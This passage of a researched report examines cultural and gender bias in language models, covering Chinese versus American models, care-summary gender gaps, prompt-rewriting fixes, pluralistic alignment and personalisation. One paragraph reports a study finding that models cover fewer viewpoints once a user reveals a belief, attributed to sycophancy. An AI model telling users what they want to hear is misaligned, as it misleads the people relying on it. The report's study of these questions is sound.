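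Chinese and American chatbots offer a larger contrast, since their developers probably use different text and different raters. *Cultural Representation Bias and Alignment Divergence in Large Language Models* (Kan, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western models consistently favoured values such as autonomy, while Chinese models favoured harmony, and attributes this to "cultural imprinting" during pretraining and human feedback. *AI models as cultural beings* (Tan, Han and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports that two versions of ChatGPT and two of Baidu's ErnieBot largely reflected the cultures their training data came from.

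*Made-in China, Thinking in America* seems to contradict both. It compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from each country, using 36 statements about morality and 19 questions about whether acts such as divorce are justifiable. All the models answered more like Americans.

The models' pattern of answers to the 19 questions was closer to Americans' than to Chinese people's by about 0.30, on a scale where identical patterns score 1. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. On the statements about morality, a model's country of origin made no significant difference. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was a Chinese citizen, made its answers only slightly more like Chinese people's.

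The findings can all be true because the studies made different comparisons. On a hypothetical collectivism scale from 0 to 10, American people might score 3, Chinese people 7, American models 2.5 and Chinese models 3.5. The Chinese models would then be more collectivist than the American ones, as Kan and colleagues found, but much closer to the American public than to the Chinese public. The studies also tested models of different ages. Tan and colleagues used ChatGPT-3.5 and 4, whereas the comparison of 20 models included newer ones such as Kimi K2.

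The language of the request may matter as much as the country of origin. MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds* describes a study in which both GPT and Baidu's ERNIE gave more independent and analytic answers in English than in Chinese. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, dispute that result. If the result holds, one model can contain several cultural patterns, and we can't say its data gives it a single set of values.

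None of these comparisons identifies the cause. Chinese models might resemble Americans because their developers use a lot of English web text, because they train on American models' answers, or because raters in both countries like similar replies. The first two possible causes are different kinds of training data, and the third is post-training. Kan and colleagues' "imprinting" includes both pretraining and feedback, so we can't tell from their result which to change.

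### Does a cultural match help users?

Unlike most researchers, Tan and colleagues measured what people achieved with a model. In an experiment, people who worked with a model from their own culture came up with more useful solutions to local tasks. Their solutions were no more novel, and a shared culture made no difference on global tasks. The researchers attribute the benefit to flow, a state of absorbed concentration, which was stronger when the user and model shared a culture.

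The benefit appeared only on local tasks. If one chatbot had simply been better than the other, it should have helped with global tasks as well. More likely, the matching model had more information about local conditions or suggested things that felt familiar. This fits the writing experiment, in which a model's suggestions about food and festivals suited Americans better than Indians.

The experiment still compares whole products. ChatGPT and ErnieBot come from different companies and differ in much more than their training data, including their post-training and design. The experiment therefore supports the claim that a cultural mismatch disadvantages users, but not that the training data causes the disadvantage. Giving people two versions of one model, one trained with extra local text and one without, would test whether it does.

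### Care records in London

Some of the clearest evidence of different treatment by gender comes from social care. Councils in England have begun to use AI to summarise long case notes. Social workers may read these summaries when deciding how much help someone needs. Rickman (2025) tested whether changing only the person's gender changes such summaries in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, a study from the London School of Economics.

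Rickman took descriptions of 617 older people from one London council and had Llama 3 write a version of each with the gender reversed. He left out records that wouldn't make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Small 2024 models from Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3 families then summarised both versions at six length settings, which gave 3,702 summaries for each gender per model. The table shows how often certain words appeared.

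| Words in the summaries | Gemma: women | Gemma: men | Llama 3: women | Llama 3: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 | 2,930 | 2,912 |
| Physical appearance | 1,832 | 2,014 | 1,854 | 1,844 |

Gemma used about 5% more physical health words and 8% more mental health words for men than for women. It also described men's needs more bluntly. "Unable" appeared 373 times for men and 276 for women, "complex" 167 times versus 105, and "disabled" 18 times versus once. In one pair, Gemma wrote that the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19" and that the woman had "subsequent health complications". Llama 3 showed no significant gender difference on any measure.

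Gemma mostly left things out of women's summaries rather than inventing illnesses for men. Rickman checked 54 medical terms and found only 18 invented mentions in the summaries by all four models in the study, 11 of them for women. Part of the reason for the omissions may be that Gemma often opened a woman's summary with a phrase such as "The text describes". It used the word "text" 5,042 times for women and 2,726 for men. Most of the summaries had a length limit, so an opening like this left less room for diagnoses.

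For most people, the difference would be small. Even the word "complex" appeared only 62 more times in men's summaries, out of 3,702. But a social worker reads each person's summary individually. In one matched pair of summaries, the man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while the woman was independent "despite her limitations". Anyone reading only those summaries would probably give the man priority.

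The study also shows that a less flattering description can be more useful. Gemma's summaries of men were more negative in tone, which might look like bias against men in a test of stereotypes. But in a system that allocates care by need, a more negative summary could help someone get care.

### Similar web data, different results

Meta and Google presumably both trained these models on large amounts of ordinary web text. If Gemma understated women's needs and Llama 3 did not, training on web text doesn't make this kind of difference inevitable.

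That doesn't prove the data was harmless. The two companies may have filtered and mixed their text differently, which would also be a difference in data. They may also have used different example answers or raters in post-training. Llama 3 had also written the gender-swapped records and tidied the originals, so it was summarising text in a style close to its own. It isn't obvious why this would hide a gender difference, but repeating the test with another model doing the rewriting would show whether it did.

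The contrast is more useful to a council than to a scientist, because a council that wants fair summaries can test several models on its own records and reject those that fail, even if it doesn't know what went wrong in training. A developer who wants to fix Gemma needs to know the cause. Training Gemma's pretrained version on Llama 3's post-training examples, or the reverse, would show whether the problem comes from the examples or the pretrained model.

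### From a different answer to a real loss

A worse answer costs someone something only if they rely on it and it changes what happens next:

average loss = difference in the answer × chance that someone acts on it × share of the difference that reaches the outcome

The largest salary difference that Kearney and colleagues found between groups was just over $400. Suppose one user in five repeats the model's figure to an employer, and half of the difference carries over into their salary. The average loss would be $400 × 0.2 × 0.5, or $40. Both fractions are invented because the study did not track salary negotiations. The loss could grow over time if each later rise is a percentage of the starting salary.

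In health, most of the evidence also covers only the model's output. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, reports that 93.7% of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias detected it. That count doesn't show how large the differences were, and researchers may be less likely to publish a study that finds no bias. The review also includes a study in which GPT-3.5 described men in recommendation letters as more assertive and independent than women, but a skewed letter doesn't show that a candidate lost a job.

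Rickman's study has no data on the care that people received. He argues that a summary can affect how urgently a social worker responds, and that a later in-person visit should correct some false impressions but probably not all. *Study* (Shein, 2025), an article for the trade site eWeek, reports that more than half of England's councils use AI systems that may downplay women's needs. But it doesn't establish which models those councils use, and Llama 3's results show how much the choice of model matters.

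Tan and colleagues provide the nearest thing to field evidence. They repeated their test of cultural match in workplaces, using reports from supervisors and their subordinates, and found the same pattern as in their experiment. This suggests that the effect isn't limited to an artificial task, though they measured creative performance, not pay or promotion. Workers who use a model from their own culture may also differ from their colleagues in other ways, such as their language or the customers they serve.

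A council could measure a real loss directly. It could give AI summaries to some teams of social workers, chosen at random, and compare the weekly hours of care that men and women receive:

effect = (men's hours − women's hours) with AI summaries − (men's hours − women's hours) without them

Subtracting the second gap removes any difference that already existed between men and women, whether it came from their needs or from the social workers' habits. A positive result would mean that the summaries had shifted care towards men. To connect that shift to the training data, the council would have to compare two versions of one model that differ only in their training data.

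## What happens when the default is changed

A company can try to reduce differences in how its model treats users without knowing what causes them. The cheapest way to start is to use software that alters a message before it reaches the model, which is possible even if the model is closed. Retraining costs more but can change the default for everyone. A platform can also leave the model as it is and give it information about each user, so that fewer answers depend on a default.

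### Rewriting the request

In *Prompt Fairness*, Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025) tried two remedies of this kind on small open models. In majority voting, software rewords a request several times, collects an answer to each version and keeps the most common answer. In neutral rewriting, the software removes signs of who is asking from the request.

The researchers imitated different users by having Llama 2 reword questions as if a white or Black man or woman had asked them. One question was whether a person with a given age, job and education earned more than $50,000 a year. The model's predictions were right 60% of the time for the "Black female" versions, 70% for both white groups and 75% for the "Black male" versions. Majority voting cut the largest divergence between two groups' answers from 0.16 to about 0.09, where 0 means identical patterns of answers. In a second test using sentence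 fragments from Wikipedia, neutral rewriting cut the largest divergence from 0.28 to 0.22 on a similar measure.

These results are weak evidence about real users, because some of the imitations were caricatures. One "Black female" version opened with "Hey girl", used "edumacation" and ended with Llama's apology for being unable to fulfil the request. As printed in the paper, it also lacks the person's age, job and education, which the "white male" version includes. The model answered this version incorrectly, possibly because those details were missing.

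The neutral rewriting has a similar problem. According to the appendix, the researchers changed Llama's instruction from rewording a question as a Black woman would to rewording it "as if it was asked by another person". If so, the neutral versions never contained a group's style. The test then shows that similar requests get similar answers, which is less useful than knowing whether software can remove a group's style from a message that a real person wrote.

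Majority voting can also widen the accuracy gap between groups. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time for one group and 60% for another, and its mistakes are independent. A vote over five answers raises these rates to about 84% and 68%, so the gap grows from 10 points to 15. Voting narrows the gap only if the rewording removes whatever lowered the accuracy. It also costs at least five times as much per answer, and it works only for answers that software can count, which rules out cover letters.

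### Keeping the content the same for everyone

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, took a more selective approach:

1. A program finds phrases that state the user's identity, such as "I am a senior citizen". A language model then judges whether the answer depends on each phrase.
2. Another model deletes the irrelevant phrases, and the main model answers what remains.
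3. As an option, the model adjusts the presentation of the answer to suit the user. If a check finds that the meaning has changed, the user gets the unadjusted answer.

The researchers tested the first two steps with 18 identities, three open models and four sets of questions. They measured the average distance between each identity's score and the mean of all 18. They report that the method reduced this distance by 77% on average, although their figures for the four tests (77%, 89%, 73% and 57%) average 74%. Accuracy didn't fall. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 scored 80.5% with the method and 80.3% when the user gave no identity.

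The percentages make the benefit sound larger than it was, because scores in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test started within about 1.5 points of the mean. The exception was gpt-oss-20B on general knowledge, where the method cut the average distance from 4.5 points to 0.25. Instructing the models to ignore identity was less reliable and made their refusals of harmful requests 32% more uneven.

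People who checked 500 rewritten questions agreed with the rewriting 98.8% of the time. In one failure, the software deleted "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. An error like that is harmless in a question about hair but could matter in one about symptoms. The method also needs extra model calls for every request, and it handles only identities that users state, not those suggested by their dialect or tone.

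Extending the rewriting to style would risk losing more of what the user meant. In African American Language, "she be forgetting her pills" describes a habit. A rewriter that turns this into "she is forgetting her pills" no longer conveys that it happens regularly, which is the detail a doctor would most want. Removing hedges could also remove real doubt. "Neutral" English is a default too, and in practice it would probably mean standard English, so everyone's requests would come to resemble those of the people models already understand best. A better design might use the neutral version to get the facts right and the original to set the tone of the reply.

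### Training for more than one answer

Pluralistic alignment is the attempt to train models that reflect people's disagreements instead of pooling their preferences. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of it.

| Form | What the model does | Where it fits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Gives the full range of reasonable answers | Advice, contested questions | Deciding what is reasonable without creating false balance |
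| Steerable pluralism | Answers from a perspective that someone specifies | Customised assistants | Broad labels can turn people into stereotypes |
| Distributional pluralism | Gives each answer as often as a chosen population would | Simulating surveys | Choosing the population |

The name "Overton" comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas the public considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if suggestive but inconclusive evidence supports it, or if large parts of the population would agree with it.

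A model that gives each answer as often as the population wants it can serve individual users badly. Suppose 70% of users want answer A and 30% want B. If the model gives A 70% of the time without knowing who is asking, it satisfies 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of users. Always giving A would satisfy 70%. The proportional model is better for the minority, who each have a 30% chance of a suitable answer instead of none, but the majority loses more in total than the minority gains. An answer containing both A and B could satisfy everyone willing to read the part they don't need.

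Matching a population overall can also hide errors about the groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe two equally large groups, one in which 80% of people choose option A and another in which 20% do. A model that swapped the two groups' answers would still match the overall split of 50 to 50. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) raises the further objection that existing inequalities shape the opinions in a population, so a model that copies those opinions may repeat the same exclusions.

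Researchers have made some progress in training models this way. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) describes a method that gave the best-calibrated probabilities in 9 of 15 comparisons with pretrained and ordinary instruction-trained models. It usually only matched the pretrained models at adapting to examples in a prompt, so much of its benefit came from avoiding losses caused by normal post-training. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a single small model trained to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system needed a group of models and another to summarise their answers.

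### How much of the range do models cover?

For *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (2025), Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues put contested questions to 1,208 Americans. Each participant wrote their view on three questions, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on other people's statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the people who held that viewpoint gave the answer an average rating of at least 4 out of 5.

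The models covered 35% to 41% of the viewpoints on average. All eight models' answers together covered only 69%, so a user who compared several chatbots would still miss many views. When the researchers gave more weight to common viewpoints, the average score was 0.48, lower than the 0.52 a model would have scored by satisfying only the largest group on every question. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

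Models that other raters had judged more politically neutral tended to cover fewer viewpoints. The comparison included only seven models, so the link could easily be due to chance, but it is plausible because a bland answer can leave people out without taking a side. Similarly, models that avoided gender wrote almost no female animals.

A model's answers may also cover fewer views when the user reveals a belief. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* reports this effect and attributes it to sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. Personalisation could therefore undo some of the benefit of pluralistic training.

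### Giving raters something to choose between

Preference training can't teach a model to prefer an answer that raters never saw. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) tested how often this happens by showing 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India four answers to each of 20 everyday requests. Three answers expressed different values, such as religious, secular and balanced ones, and the fourth was Llama's default.

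People's choices varied widely in every country. Almost all of the English answers from 21 models were on the secular and self-expression side of the cultural map described earlier, compared with 41% of people's preferences. The 41% excludes the times when participants chose Llama's default answer, so it may understate how many people like what models already write.

Developers usually collect preferences by having a model answer the same request several times. On average, only 15% of the sets of four answers produced this way included one with traditional values, and 30% included one with survival values. Instructing a model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" instead raised these shares to 60% and 53%.

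The researchers then fine-tuned two Llama models to favour particular values. When trained on ordinary sets of answers, the new models beat the originals only about half the time, no better than chance. When trained on the varied sets, they won roughly 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers in the training data and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that models can learn a value when the data includes it, but not that people who hold that value liked the new answers better.

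The team used this method to build the Community Alignment dataset, which contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are not in English. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so developers can see disagreements that a single rating would hide. Data like this is expensive, since annotators earned $28 to $90 an hour. Developers still have to decide what to do with the disagreements.

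### Memory, profiles and local models

A fact that a model remembers about a user may not apply to the current request. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) gives the example of a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for music to help them sleep. The memory system retrieves the preference because the request also concerns music, and the model recommends fast tracks. The paper proposes that the model first infer what the user wants now, then decide whether the memory is relevant.

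A profile that users write themselves avoids some of these errors and lets them see what it contains. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025), which compared ChatGPT's memory with its custom instructions, warns that people may not know when a model has profiled them. In OpenAI's tests of names, custom instructions led to less stereotyping than memory did. But custom instructions help only people who know about them.

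Regional or national models could help whole populations without asking anyone to write a profile. In *Why Cultural Awareness is Essential for Global AI* (2026), a survey by the AI company Cohere, 89.5% of the participants whose main language wasn't English said they switched to another language when using AI, mainly to get better answers. One participant asked in English for the average cost of a wedding and got figures unrelated to Egypt. The 81 participants were volunteers, and half worked in technology or engineering, so the survey is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

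A model that assumed Egyptian prices, laws and customs would have answered the Egyptian user better. Having a local developer doesn't guarantee local assumptions, since Chinese models also leaned American. A model built for one country still has a default, which may suit the average citizen but fail immigrants and minorities.

The model could instead ask the user which country they mean. Asking is worthwhile when:

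chance that the assumption is wrong × cost of a wrong answer > cost of asking

If one user in five would lose ten minutes to advice for the wrong country, the average loss is two minutes, so a question that takes 20 seconds is worth asking. However, the four users whom the default would have served also spend those 20 seconds and gain nothing. This may be why companies that measure average satisfaction discourage questions.

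### Personalisation and stereotypes

If a model adapts to a user without asking, it has to infer what the user is like, often from the groups they seem to belong to. *Alignment by Stereotyping* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects individuals. Seven models answered 55 World Values Survey questions on behalf of each of 1,000 people who had taken the survey. The models received either no information about the person, a profile listing facts such as age, education and continent, or a simulated conversation that gradually revealed such facts.

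The table shows four of the models. "Fit" is the correlation between the model's answers and the person's own. "Pull" is the share of people whose own answers were further from the group's typical answers than the model's were. If another randomly chosen member of the same group answered instead of the model, pull would be about 50%.

| Model | Fit, no information | Fit, profile | Fit, conversation | Pull, profile (%) | Pull, conversation (%) |
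|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.54–0.57 | 80.8 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 83.2 | 71.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 79.8 | 40.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.53–0.55 | 55.3 | 43.8 |

Profiles improved the fit for all four models, but they also pulled the models' picture of most people towards their group. Conversations reduced this pull, which the researchers present as an advantage. For GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek, though, less stereotyping didn't mean a more accurate picture of the person, because conversations made the fit worse than giving the models no information.

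A strong pull may also partly reflect sensible guessing. Someone who knows only a person's age, education and continent will usually do best by predicting the typical answers of such people, and a forecaster who always did this would have a pull of 100%. So the experiment doesn't prove that GPT-5.1 exaggerates the differences between groups. The more practical problem is that a short profile contains almost nothing about how a person differs from their group.

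Other tests show the same conflict. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) studied models that take speech as input. Models that adapted more to gender when asked to personalise also stereotyped more by gender when not asked to. Explicitly stating the speaker's gender or age increased both adaptation and stereotyping. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) also found that explicit statements of identity produced more bias than subtler cues, but noted that users rarely make such statements. Experiments that rely on them may therefore overstate the bias in everyday use.

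Wu and Bodhwani point out that a changed answer isn't necessarily a more accurate one. They suggest comparing the model with real members of the group before and after it adapts:

gain = distance from the group before adapting − distance after

By this measure, naming the country in the cultural-map experiment improved the result for Jordan but worsened it for Finland. They also recommend testing models on questions where groups agree, because a model that produces differences between groups on those questions is stereotyping.

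### A friendly chatbot and a direct one

Companies could also adapt a chatbot's manner to the user's gender, for instance by making it warmer with women. In *Mind the Style*, Derner, Kučera and colleagues (2026) tested whether women and men respond differently to a chatbot's style. They gave 470 Americans a map of a fictional city and eight minutes to find an embassy. Participants got directions from a friendly chatbot, a curt one or written instructions. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1.

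About 76% of people succeeded with the friendly chatbot and 62% with the direct one. Users of the friendly version were also six points more satisfied on a scale from 19 to 133. The effect of style on success didn't differ significantly between women and men (p = 0.14). Women had 2.9 times the odds of success with the friendly version, while men had about 1.4 times the odds, a difference that could be due to chance.

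Derner and colleagues warn against giving women a friendly chatbot and men a direct one, since this could reinforce stereotypes. They recommend letting users choose the style instead. Their results also don't support assigning styles by gender. Men, too, were estimated to be more likely to find the embassy with the friendly version, so giving them the direct one might have lowered their chances.

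The friendly chatbot may have succeeded because it was instructed to repeat the directions patiently if the user was confused, rather than because it was warm. The direct chatbot had no such instruction. Written directions worked best, perhaps because they included details that both chatbots had to withhold until someone asked, such as which of several churches was the right one. For this task, complete information probably mattered more than style.

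### One request, four ways

Suppose three people send the same message: "My mother is 81 and can't manage alone any more. What should I do?" Meera lives in Pune and wants her mother to move in with her. Anita lives in Leeds, works full-time and is looking for a care home. Tom lives in Ohio and, like Meera, wants to look after his mother himself.

With a fixed Western default, the model might explain how to compare care homes, hire a carer and protect one's own time. This mostly suits Anita, though the legal advice may be American. It doesn't help Meera or Tom much, and it might make them feel their plan is unusual.

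A model that infers a profile of each user might advise both Meera and Anita to bring their mother home and share the work among relatives, because both have Indian names and have asked about Diwali recipes. Meera gets a better answer than before, Anita gets a worse one, and Tom still gets the list of care homes. If the model also infers gender, its advice could assume that the daughters will provide the care and Tom will pay for it. None of the three would know that the advice differed between users.

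If the model uses stated preferences, Anita gets British information about paid care because she has written in her profile that she lives in Leeds and intends to keep her job. Meera and Tom benefit only if they have written something similar. Anita will get the wrong advice if she later loses the job and forgets to update her profile.

If the model asks a clarifying question about where the mother lives, what she needs help with and what she wants, all three users can get suitable advice. The question also brings in the mother's wishes, which a profile of her child would probably leave out. But it delays the advice, which matters to someone whose mother is leaving hospital that afternoon. Some people also don't yet know what they want and would find a few options more useful than a question.

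The approaches also help different numbers of people. In this invented example, of 100 people who send the message, 60 want paid care and 40 want to provide care at home.

| Approach | Assumption | Want paid care: well served | Want care at home: well served | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed default | Everyone gets advice on paid care | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 60 |
| Inferred profile | The guess is right 80% of the time | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |
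| Stated preference | 30% have stated one, and the rest get the default | 60 of 60 | 12 of 40 | 72 |
| Clarifying question | 90% reply, and the rest give up | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 90 |

Inferring people's preferences serves more of them than relying on stated preferences, but it fails 12 people whom the default would have served. Relying on stated preferences leaves nobody worse off than the default, but 28 of the 40 people who want to provide care at home still get the wrong advice. The model could also give the default answer first and then ask its question. If the people who don't reply keep the first answer, this would serve 96 of the 100, although 36 of them would first read advice meant for someone else.
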